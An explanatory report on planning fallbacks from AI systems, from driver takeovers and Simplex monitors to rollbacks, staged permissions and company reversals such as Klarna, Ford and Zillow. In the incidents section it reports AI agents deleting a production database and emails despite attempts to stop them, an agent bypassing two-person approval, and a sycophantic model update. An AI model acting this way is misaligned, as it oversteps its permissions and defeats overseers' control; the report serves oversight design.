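The reserve adds less cost if it does useful work in the meantime. The office already needs people to decide a random sample of claims so that it can compare their decisions with the AI's, and one assessor can decide about 1,000 claims a month. If the office would pay for that sample anyway, the reserve adds only the $2,000 for former staff, and the break-even chance falls to about 1.4%.

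Under the break-even rule, a cheaper fallback also lowers the office's trigger for leaving from four months to less than two. In a long spell, the office pays $200,000 in total instead of $480,000, saving $280,000, and the reserve is worth its full $10,000 if the monthly chance of such a spell exceeds 3.6%. Short spells reduce this benefit. In a two-month spell, an office with a reserve pays $200,000 because it has already left, while an office without one stays and loses $120,000.

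The reserve also helps only if the former staff turn up and still know the job. If there is a 50% chance that they will, and the office saves nothing when they don't, the break-even chance doubles from 7% to 14%. The office can reduce that uncertainty by paying for mandatory practice days instead of just keeping a list of names.

### Keeping the choice open

So far, the office has only compared keeping the reserve with dismissing it. It can also keep the reserve for a while and decide later. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why this can be valuable. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody can undo the development and better information may arrive later. They showed that the chance to learn favours waiting, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. In *Investment Decisions Under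 Uncertainty*, Henry similarly showed that someone who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose an audit in three months will settle whether the AI is sound. The audit has a 25% chance of finding serious faults, in which case the office will have to fall back at once. Otherwise the office won't need the reserve this year.

- Dismissing the reserve now costs nothing today but gives up the $140,000 saving if the audit goes badly.
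- Keeping the reserve until it is needed or the year ends costs $97,500 on average and saves an average of $35,000.
- Keeping it for three months and then deciding costs $30,000 and also saves an average of $35,000.

An office that considers only the two permanent choices will dismiss the reserve, but waiting for the audit is better by $5,000. Waiting is better only because the office will learn something from the audit. If managers expect to know no more in three months than they do today, waiting costs money and only delays the decision.

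Arrow and Fisher's argument also doesn't justify keeping options open at any price, because the office can't recover the money it spends on a reserve either. If the chance of a bad audit were 20%, the expected saving would be $28,000, and the office should dismiss the reserve now.

### When the AI is improving quickly

A reserve is harder to justify when the AI is improving rapidly. If the monthly chance of needing a fallback is 10% today and halves every six months, it will drop below the 7% break-even point in about three months, and the reserve will then cost more than it is expected to save. Park and colleagues' index of AI capability, which averages scores on four professional and academic tests relative to human experts, rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 in March 2023 to 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Test scores don't show that a system can settle claims, but an office that planned a five-year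 reserve in 2023 would have based it on an AI very different from those available two years later.

The human team may also stop being the best alternative. If the AI's worst months eventually cost $90,000, the office has no financial reason to return to a team that costs $100,000. The office could also return to an earlier version of the AI, and each good new version improves that option. If last year's version costs $70,000 a month, reinstalling it after a faulty update is better than hiring ten assessors.

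A fallback may still be needed after the AI improves. A government order or a vendor's collapse can take away even an excellent system, along with its earlier versions. People may also practise less as the AI gets better, which makes a fallback more expensive as it becomes less likely. If the monthly chance of a fallback halves from 8% to 4%, but the amount the reserve saves in each fallback doubles from $140,000 to $280,000, the reserve is worth as much as before.

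The office should therefore recalculate the reserve every few months and cut it in stages. It can stop the payments to former staff first if their practice days no longer save enough. It should keep the assessor who decides the random sample for longer, because it needs that work to tell whether the AI has really improved.

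## Carrying out the handoff

A reserve saves the claims office money only if the work reaches it in usable condition. While the office is moving claims to people, the AI may still be making payments, and some files will be half finished. How much an operator can fix during the handoff depends on the time available. A driver has seconds to take over from a self-driving car, a software company may need hours to reinstall an earlier version, and an office that has to hire people needs months.

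### Handoffs that take seconds

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is the time from this request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first intervention. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people take when they are in no hurry.

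Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were faster the next time. Age made no consistent difference.

A car that allows only the average time drivers need to take over doesn't give slower drivers enough time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended allowances of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they used to compare these allowances with actual takeover times, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended allowance was 6 seconds longer. More time helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

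#### Touching the controls and driving well

A driver's first intervention is a poor guide to when they are driving well again. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people in a simulator for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. Nine in ten highly distracted drivers were in position to steer and brake within 6–7 seconds, and they turned off the automation about a second later. But it took 12–15 seconds before they had looked at the mirror and speedometer, and the researchers treated those glances as signs that drivers understood the situation.

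Drivers can take even longer to steer steadily. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014) reports another simulator experiment, in which drivers needed around 35–40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. Their steering was steadier when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road.

Pilots can also struggle when they take over from an autopilot. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and a pilot took the controls within seconds. The crew never recognised that the plane had stalled, and it hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later.

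On real roads, danger often increases just after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 2,031 cases in which a car was closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5% of cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the handoff than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

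These figures don't show that the drivers made things worse, since people tend to take over when a situation is already deteriorating. Even a good response needs time to work. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes 2 metres per second squared harder than the car ahead, the gap will stop shrinking at 5 metres. But the time to collision will keep falling at first. By Wang and Zhou's formula, it would rise immediately only if the difference in braking were above 3.3 metres per second squared. A claims backlog can likewise keep growing for weeks after a competent team takes over, and a manager who mistakes this for failure may return the work to a bad AI.

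#### When the driver doesn't respond

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, turns off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else, and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually by putting on the hazard lights and slowing to a stop. It must normally give the driver at least ten seconds before starting this manoeuvre, but it can start sooner after a severe failure.

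At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 160 metres. The system therefore has to issue its takeover demand while it can still drive safely on its own for half a kilometre.

Judging by Kuehn and colleagues' results, most distracted drivers can switch off the automation within ten seconds, but many would not yet understand the traffic around them. The manoeuvre, which protects against a driver who does nothing, does not help if the driver takes control before understanding the traffic.

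A car with no driver needs its own fallback from the start. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The claims office can easily copy the idea. For example, if nobody acknowledges an alert about the AI within a day, the software could stop the AI from paying any claim above $1,000. Without such a rule, a faulty AI keeps paying claims until someone responds to the alert.

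### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could safely use a controller they couldn't fully verify. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Both controllers read the sensors and propose a command.
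2. The monitor calculates where the untrusted controller's command could take the system before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor uses the simple controller's command instead.
5. The simple controller stays in charge until the system is well away from danger.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Waiting for a collision or some other harm would be too late.

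The longer a handoff takes, the earlier it has to start. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the car needs 50 metres to stop once that controller takes over. The car also covers some distance during the handoff, while the untrusted controller is still in charge and may be accelerating the car. The table shows how far from the obstacle the handoff must begin.

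| Handoff time | Car holds its speed | Car accelerates at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 52 m | 53 m |
| 1 second | 70 m | 82 m |
| 3 seconds | 110 m | 154 m |
| 10 seconds | 250 m | 500 m |

An automatic backup that is already running can take over in a tenth of a second. A human backup might need ten seconds, so the handoff would have to begin several hundred metres before the problem, perhaps before anyone could see it.

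The claims office can't get a Simplex guarantee, because nobody has verified its human team in this sense and wrong payments can stay hidden for months. But it can set its trigger the same way. Suppose it can absorb $300,000 of excess loss before it runs out of cash. If the AI loses $60,000 a month and a handoff takes two months, the office must start the handoff by the time it has lost $180,000, before the break-even trigger of $240,000. If the AI's losses could double during the handoff, the office must start at $60,000. With a reserve that can take over in two weeks, it could wait until $270,000 at the current rate of loss, so it would reach the break-even trigger first.

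#### Returning control too early

If the monitor returned control to the untrusted controller as soon as the simple controller restored a safe distance, the untrusted controller might immediately cause the same problem again. The car would then alternate between braking and accelerating. Engineers prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away, a form of hysteresis, or by setting a minimum time before the return. After repeated switches, the simple controller can stay in charge until someone finds the cause.

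Switching rapidly between the AI system and its backup is worse when the backup is a person, because people need time to perform well after taking over. If a driver needs 35 seconds to steer steadily and the automation takes over again after 20, the driver is in control only while steering unsteadily. Similarly, an office that fires its new assessors after a month pays them for their slow start and loses the faster work that would have followed.

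### Handoffs that take hours

Reinstalling earlier software can be quick and easy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Two days later the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began reinstating the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

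OpenAI still had the earlier version, which had been working days before and could continue the same conversations. Users had also had little time to get used to the new version. But restoring the earlier one couldn't undo what people had already done on the new version's advice.

Going back to the previous version takes more work if the new version has changed the data. Suppose an update to the claims software stores decisions in a format that the previous version can't read. After six days, the office could restore a backup from before the update, but it would have to re-enter about 2,000 new claims. Saving decisions in both formats for the first few weeks would avoid this.

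Users may also have adapted to the system being withdrawn. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Staff who have built their routines around the new version may likewise object to a fallback, as may claimants who have come to expect a decision the same day.

#### Actions the AI has already taken

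Reinstalling software doesn't recover a payment or recall a letter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 reported incidents involving AI systems into 12 kinds of failure in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. People can undo an action only if it leaves intact what they need for the repair, such as a backup or an empty place in the queue.

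Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits on an AI's authority for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. An operator can often delay an irreversible action to leave time to cancel it. If the claims office held every payment for two days, then at any moment it could still cancel about 670 payments. Honest claimants would wait two days longer for their money, so the office might hold only large or unusual payments.

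#### Stopping the AI completely

An AI may also keep acting after somebody tries to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe a Meta employee who watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In another incident, nobody noticed the instructions waiting in a trading agent's queue until the agent had transferred about $106,200 of cryptocurrency to an attacker.

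Before it reinstalls anything, the office should therefore:

1. stop the AI from starting new claims
2. cancel any payments and letters waiting in its queue
3. withdraw its access to the payment system and claims records
4. list everything it has done since the fault began.

The office can then test the earlier version on a few claims before giving it the rest.

### Handoffs that take months

With a new human team, the office also has to decide what to do with unfinished claims. If it receives 10,000 claims a month and each takes two weeks to settle, about 5,000 are open at any time. Letting the AI finish them would leave a faulty system in charge of some claims for another two weeks. If people take them over and need five minutes to read each file, catching up will take about 420 hours, or roughly two and a half months of one assessor's time. That costs about $21,000, which would take much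 of the $50,000 allowance for backlog and lower quality.

The office can reduce this cost by letting the AI finish small claims that need only a final letter. For the others, assessors need a short record of what the AI has decided, what it has promised the claimant and which documents are still missing, because it can take them much longer to understand a file than to open it.

Moving the claims in weekly groups is safer than moving them all on one day. The office can start with new claims, which have no history to read, and make the groups larger as the assessors get faster. Each claim should have one owner at a time, so the AI and an assessor don't both pay it.

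### Steps between full operation and shutdown

An operator with a slightly faulty AI may not need a full fallback. But Wang and colleagues found that many systems offered no intermediate option. When Figma's design tool repeatedly produced copies of Apple's weather app, for example, the company disabled the whole feature. Among the 695 incidents, 81 involved too little control over what the AI was doing and 42 involved a failed attempt to stop it or hand over its work. The counts cover publicised incidents, so they don't show how common such failures are.

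Intermediate steps should limit what the AI is able to do. For example, withdrawing its access to the payment system makes payments impossible, whereas it might disregard the instruction "don't make any payments today."

The claims office could use any of the steps below. The figures are for a vendor that charges $3 a claim, or $30,000 a month, and a bad AI whose errors cost another $130,000. They leave out the one-off cost of moving to each step.

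| Step | Cost in a bad month | What the office keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation | $160,000 | The AI's speed on every claim |
| Narrower scope: people decide hard claims | $82,000 | The AI's savings on easy claims |
| Approval before action | $89,000 | Quick decisions, with a chance to stop each payment |
| Read-only use: the AI advises but can't act | $114,000 | Help for assessors and a record of the AI's performance |
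| Full return to the human team | $100,000 | Independence from the AI and its vendor |

Narrowing the AI's scope works well when the faults are concentrated in one kind of work. Waymo did this when it paused driverless freeway rides but continued on city streets. The table assumes that 3,000 hard claims account for $132,000 of the bad AI's cost and that people could decide them for $54,000. The AI would handle the other 7,000 for $28,000. The saving depends on recognising hard claims before the AI decides them.

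With approval before action, a person checks each decision before it takes effect. The table assumes that checking takes a quarter as long as deciding, so that checking costs $20,000 a month, and that reviewers prevent 70% of the cost of errors. If they start approving almost everything and prevent only 10%, the monthly total rises to $167,000, more than the office would pay without any checks. Reviewers have to prevent at least 62% for this step to cost no more than the human team.

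Wang and colleagues warn that an AI may also bypass an approval step. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and avoided the usual two-person approval for changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The claims office should therefore block the payment itself until a person approves it from an account the AI can't access.

Read-only use costs more than a full return because the office pays both the vendor and the human team, even if the AI saves assessors a fifth of their time. It may still be worthwhile for a month or two, since the office can check whether the AI has recovered without letting it pay claims. It is also a sensible first response to a fault that nobody understands yet, because withdrawing the AI's permissions takes minutes. But the office needs enough people to decide the claims, or a backlog will start the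 same day.

The office can use the same steps to bring a repaired AI back gradually. It could start with read-only use, then let the AI act with approval, and remove the checks once the results are good. Keeping the checks for too long wastes money. If errors would cost $10,000 in a good month, reviewers who catch 70% of them save $7,000 but cost $20,000.

### Testing the fallback

The office can test much of its fallback in a day:

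- Somebody who doesn't usually manage the AI stops it from a different device and checks that its queued payments have stopped too.
- The technical team restores the previous night's data on a separate computer and opens 20 random claims.
- Staff try to cancel a scheduled payment and recover a test payment that has already gone out.
- Assessors decide a random batch of live claims without AI, while somebody records how long they take to reach their normal speed and accuracy.

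The office should decide in advance what counts as a pass. For example, it might require staff to stop the AI within ten minutes and assessors to reach their normal speed by the second day. The test of assessors' speed would then have to run longer.

Some drills, like some skill tests, should be unannounced, because drivers in Merat and colleagues' study did better when they could predict the handoff. Zhang and colleagues found that practice also helps, which is a good reason to repeat drills. But results from people who have already done three drills don't show how a new assessor would cope.

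A drill shouldn't put many real claims at risk. The office could have people process 200 claims while the AI processes the same ones in the background, so that it can take over if the drill goes badly. A person costs $6 more per claim than a good AI, so the drill would add about $1,200.

A failed drill gives the office something to fix straight away, but a pass is weaker evidence. A fallback that fails one time in five will pass three drills in a row about half the time. The office should therefore vary the conditions, for instance by holding a drill during a busy week when the manager who wrote the plan is on holiday.

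## Companies that reversed automation

Several large companies have had to decide whether to take work back after automating some of it. Few of these cases fit the story journalists tend to tell about all of them, in which a company replaces its staff with AI, regrets it and asks them back.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, put an AI voice bot on its enquiries line. The bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a suitable specialist (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In late July the bank told 45 customer service staff that it might no longer need their jobs. About three weeks later it cancelled the cuts and apologised (iTnews, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

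The bank said only that it had not considered everything relevant to its business. The Finance Sector Union, which represented the staff, gives more detail in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union says managers admitted they had not allowed for an increase in calls that would last several months. The bank was already offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

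Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* mentions a claim that the bank's bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That could be true even if total calls were rising, because they might have risen further without the bot. But a reduction of that size is a poor reason to cut 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, the weekly work of nine people. Each call would have to last about 50 minutes to keep 45 people busy. The bot may also have shortened the calls that still reached staff, but the bank doesn't seem to have published a figure for that.

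The bank therefore misjudged how many people it still needed. There is no sign that the bot gave bad answers. The bank kept the bot and cancelled the layoffs, so strictly speaking it never fell back to its human baseline. Cancelling layoffs is much cheaper than rebuilding a workforce.

Staff could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. ITPro reports that Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test a chatbot's responses, chose not to return. Even an operator that reverses within a month can lose some of its most experienced people.

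Commonwealth Bank has not said how much the reversal cost. It also didn't choose the timing freely, because the Finance Sector Union had taken it to Australia's workplace tribunal and a hearing was due on 25 August, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union forced the bank to check its decision, though the bank might have found its error anyway.

The bank has since spent on both human support and AI. *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* (Willing, 2026) describes upgrades to branches and specialist teams for customers with difficult problems. The bank is also extending an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of help, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

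### Whether AI displaced Ford's engineers

In June 2026 Ford told reporters that over three years it had brought in 350 experienced engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards". The evidence that AI had replaced those engineers is weak, although headlines included Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* and Stan's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (2026).

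Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage of expertise to a 2019 restructuring, when Ford cut 7,000 jobs to reduce bureaucracy and layers of management. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Ford offered early retirement to US office staff the following year, hoping to cut another 1,400 jobs. Only people old enough to retire could accept, so the offer was likely to remove experienced staff. Ford presented these cuts as part of an $11 billion restructuring, and neither report gives AI as the reason.

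It is also unclear how many of the 350 had worked at Ford before. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* describes many of them as former employees and others as recruits from suppliers. But Ford said in a later statement, printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Anyone promoted from within had never left, so Ford can't have dismissed and then rehired all 350.

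Ford relied too much on automation. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had depended more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving its design requirements to an AI would produce a good product.

Ford kept its AI on the job but, in effect, added experienced engineers to supervise it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that an AI system still checks hoses and electrical connections in 33 plants, using more than 1,000 cameras. The engineers run weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools.

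#### The quality ranking

Ford came first among mass-market brands in JD Power's initial quality study for 2026, up from tenth a year earlier. The study counts repairs and the problems owners report in a car's first 90 days. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, compared with an average of 177 for mass-market brands.

Several other things could explain the rise. The whole industry went from 192 problems to 175, its largest one-year improvement since 1997, and Ford's engineers had no part in most other carmakers' results. Better cupholders contributed most to the industry's gain. Ford had also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one leader in 2023 and begun testing vehicles for longer. Its first place also depended on its rivals' scores, and Nissan was only four problems behind.

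The best evidence that the engineers helped comes from Carscoops, which reports that a specialist and his team found during early testing that part of the Explorer's manual tailgate closure didn't work. Ford hired such people to find faults like this, but one fault can't explain a change in a national ranking. A comparison between vehicle models that had many specialists and those that had few would be much more useful, but Ford doesn't appear to have published one.

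Recalls are no better as evidence of whether the engineers helped. Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, roughly two years after it began hiring them, but many of the recalled cars were designed before the engineers arrived.

Ford hasn't published what the 350 engineers cost either. Rosenholtz quotes chief executive Jim Farley as crediting them with savings of hundreds of millions of dollars. In Rogelberg's fuller quotation, Farley was talking about lower warranty and recall costs, which could have several causes. But even a small reduction in those costs would cover the cost of the engineers. If each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $70 million, or about 1.5% of the $4.8 billion a year that recalls were costing Ford by mid-2024.

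### Klarna's disputed reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, according to eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Early the next year it launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month.

About 15 months after the chatbot's launch, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service. The news site OODA Loop notes that the chatbot at first couldn't tell people why Klarna had rejected them for certain services.

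Many reports called this a reversal, and *Information Age*, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, wrote that Klarna had rehired some of the staff it had replaced. In Mousicos's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (2025), however, Siemiatkowski describes the change as a shift in priorities towards better service rather than a retreat from AI.

The details mostly support him. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive describes a pilot programme for flexible remote workers, who Klarna hoped would eventually replace the thousands of agents it employed through other companies. Replacing these agents with better-paid workers doesn't take any chats away from the chatbot. Klarna later raised its estimate of the chatbot's work from the equivalent of 700 full-time agents to 853, and said it had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work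 of 853 employees* (2025).

Those estimates come from Klarna, which went public in 2025, and they depend on what it counts. The first month's 2.3 million chats, divided among 700 agents, is about 3,300 each. Siemiatkowski later described 1.3 million "errands" a month as the work of 800 people, or about 1,600 each. An errand may take several chats, so both figures could be right, but nobody outside Klarna can check how many agents it would need if the chatbot stopped.

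Falling back may also be getting harder. Klarna expects its workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of its staff leave each year (Fortune, 2026). If it replaced none of them, it would have 1,920 employees after two years. Shrinking this way avoids severance pay, but the company doesn't choose who leaves, and the people with the best offers elsewhere may go first.

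### Why IBM is a weak example

Information Age also wrote that IBM had rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources department with AI, but IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave a different account. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that AI could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years. Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM had used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople.

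In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. The company had rewritten the jobs so that new recruits would spend less time on tasks AI can do and more on work such as dealing with customers. Its human resources software kept answering routine questions. Some reports nevertheless treated the hiring as an admission that AI couldn't do the work.

The announcement also described planned hiring and gave no starting figure, so tripling could mean 300 recruits or 15,000. The hiring would count as a fallback only if IBM gave people the work its AI had been doing, and there is no evidence that it did.

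### Two older cases with better cost records

#### Zillow's exit from buying homes

The property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018. It used algorithms to forecast each home's sale price, then bought the home, repaired it and put it back on the market. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032.

Many of those homes turned out to be worth less than Zillow had paid. On 18 October 2021 the company stopped making new offers, at first blaming a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had been far less predictable than the company had expected.

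Because Zillow is publicly traded, it had to report the costs of leaving the home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million on homes it was still going to buy. It estimated that closing the business, including severance and ending contracts, would cost roughly $175–230 million.

Under the break-even rule, an operator leaves once its excess loss equals the cost of leaving. Zillow's losses were 2.4 to 3.3 times the cost of closing its home-buying business, so by this rule it left too late. But Zillow couldn't see most of the loss as it happened. If an algorithm overpays by $20,000 for a home in June, the loss may not show until the home sells in October, and by then the company has bought thousands more.

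A limit on unsold homes would have helped Zillow more than a lower trigger, because it would have capped the loss from any error, however late the company discovered it. The drawback is that Zillow would also have bought fewer homes in good times.

Both the algorithm and management decisions contributed to the loss. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had raised offers to win more homes and had given the company's human pricing experts less say. An operator can't tell from the total loss how much came from bad forecasts and how much from its own decision to buy quickly.

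Zillow stopped buying homes entirely, so it didn't have to rebuild a team of human buyers, though it needed much of 2022 to sell the homes it still owned. It continued to publish automated estimates of home values on its website, where a $20,000 error costs the company far less than it would in a home purchase.

#### Boeing's fuselage robots

Boeing used robots to install fasteners in the body of the 777 airliner, a job mechanics had previously done by hand. The robots worked in pairs, one outside the metal skin and one inside. The pairs had trouble staying synchronized, and mechanics had to finish work that the robots left incomplete. The robots followed programmed instructions, so this is a case of older automation rather than AI.

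In November 2019, Gates reported in The Seattle Times' *Boeing abandons its failed fuselage robots on the 777X, handing the job back to machinists* that Boeing was giving up the robots after six years of trouble that had cost millions of dollars. That figure is much vaguer than Zillow's, and it doesn't separate the cost of the robots' mistakes from the cost of going back to machinists.

Boeing returned only part of the work to mechanics. It adopted smaller machines that move along a track and drill the holes, while mechanics put in the fasteners. Boeing had already divided the work this way on another aircraft, and the arrangement kept machines on the part of the job they did well.

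Boeing also avoided the hardest part of a fallback because its mechanics were still employed and in practice, having completed the robots' unfinished work for years. The same arrangement may have delayed the decision to fall back, since robots look cheaper than they are if a company records the mechanics' overtime as an ordinary labour cost.

### Waymo's second freeway pause

The robotaxi company Waymo reacted much faster. In November 2026 several of its cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). As of 18 November, its cars were still giving more than half a million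 rides a week on city streets.

Waymo could cut back its service within days because it didn't have to hire or retrain anybody. Other companies employ the human drivers, who practise every day whether or not Waymo's cars are on the freeway. Waymo loses fares during a pause, but it doesn't pay for the replacement rides. Its passengers pay for them or lose time.

The freeway pause may also make passengers less safe. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that held on freeways, human drivers would have about 56 injury crashes over the distance in which Waymo's cars had ten. Some passengers probably took a slower Waymo ride through the city or stayed home, so the pause may have added far fewer crashes than this suggests.

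The 82% figure comes from Waymo, which has an interest in a favorable number. Most of those miles were also on city streets, because the company had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier. An average is also a poor measure of a fault that appears at construction sites. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a mistake that one car makes at a closure could happen at many other closures on the same night. California had good reason to act on a rare failure even if the cars were safer overall.

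Waymo had already paused and resumed once before its second pause within a year. Under the two-way tally, frequent switching is reasonable when pausing and resuming put little burden on the operator. An operator that also counted the burden on the public might switch less often, or might restrict its cars only near roadworks.

### What the surveys count

News stories about these companies often cite surveys to suggest that they are typical. The main figures come from businesses with something to sell to worried employers:

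| Organisation | What it sells | Figure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | Workforce-planning software | 55% of leaders who cut jobs because of AI regret it | Opinion survey |
| Robert Half | Recruitment services | 29% have rehired after AI-related cuts | Employers' own reports |
| Gartner | Research and advice for executives | Half of companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027 | Forecast |
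| Gartner | Research and advice for executives | 20% of customer service leaders had cut staff because of AI | Employers' own reports |

Each figure covers less than it seems to, though a commercial interest doesn't make it wrong. AI vendors have the opposite interest and publish their own success stories. Microsoft, for example, describes the improvements at Commonwealth Bank from a contact-centre system it helped build.

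In Orgvue's 2025 survey of 1,163 business leaders, 39% had made people redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies, which is about 21% of everyone surveyed. This could mean that they shouldn't have cut the jobs, but it could also mean that they dismissed the wrong people or handled the redundancies badly, in which case they may still be pleased with the AI.

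Robert Half's 29% figure is the closest to a count of reversals, but its meaning depends on which companies it is a percentage of. If 39% of companies cut jobs because of AI, then 29% of those companies would be about 11% of all companies, whereas 29% of all companies would be nearly three-quarters of those that made cuts. Rehiring also doesn't have to mean that the company took work back from its AI. A growing company can hire more people while its AI does as much as before, and Klarna did something similar.

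Gartner's forecast can't be confirmed until the end of 2027, and checking it will be hard because Gartner expects many of the rehired staff to have different job titles. If the forecast came true and Gartner's survey of 321 service leaders were typical, about 10% of service departments would have cut staff because of AI and then rehired, far fewer than the phrase "half of companies" suggests.

This forecast is easy to confuse with an earlier one from Gartner. In March 2025 the firm predicted that half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027, which would not involve rehiring if they had not yet dismissed anyone.

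#### Official data on stopping

Government statistics are less likely to be exaggerated, but they mostly measure how many companies use AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) analysed the early answers and found that businesses often used AI for tasks that workers had done, but few had reduced employment because of it.

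Many businesses can stop using AI even while the published share that use it rises. A rise from 20% to 25% could mean that 6% of all businesses started and 1% stopped, or that 15% started and 10% stopped. The share among large American companies fell for a while in the summer of 2025, so either more of them stopped than started or the sample changed, but the published figure didn't show which companies stopped or why.

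The bureau surveys the same businesses more than once, so researchers could follow those that report using AI and later report that they don't. But a business that hands claims work back to people and keeps AI for writing emails would still count as a user. No official series seems to record fallbacks on particular tasks.

### Whether the companies waited too long

Judging a company's timing requires knowing when the automation became worse than the alternative, how much the company lost each month after that, and what going back cost. Little of this information is public.

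| Company | Time before the change | What prompted it | Published cost of the change | What stayed automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | About two months after the bot's launch | A union's challenge | None | Directing calls |
| Ford | About four years after the 2019 job cuts | Defects and recalls | None | Camera inspections |
| Klarna | About 15 months after launch | Concern about quality | None | Most service chats |
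| Zillow | About three and a half years after launch | Losses on homes | $175–230 million to close | Home value estimates |
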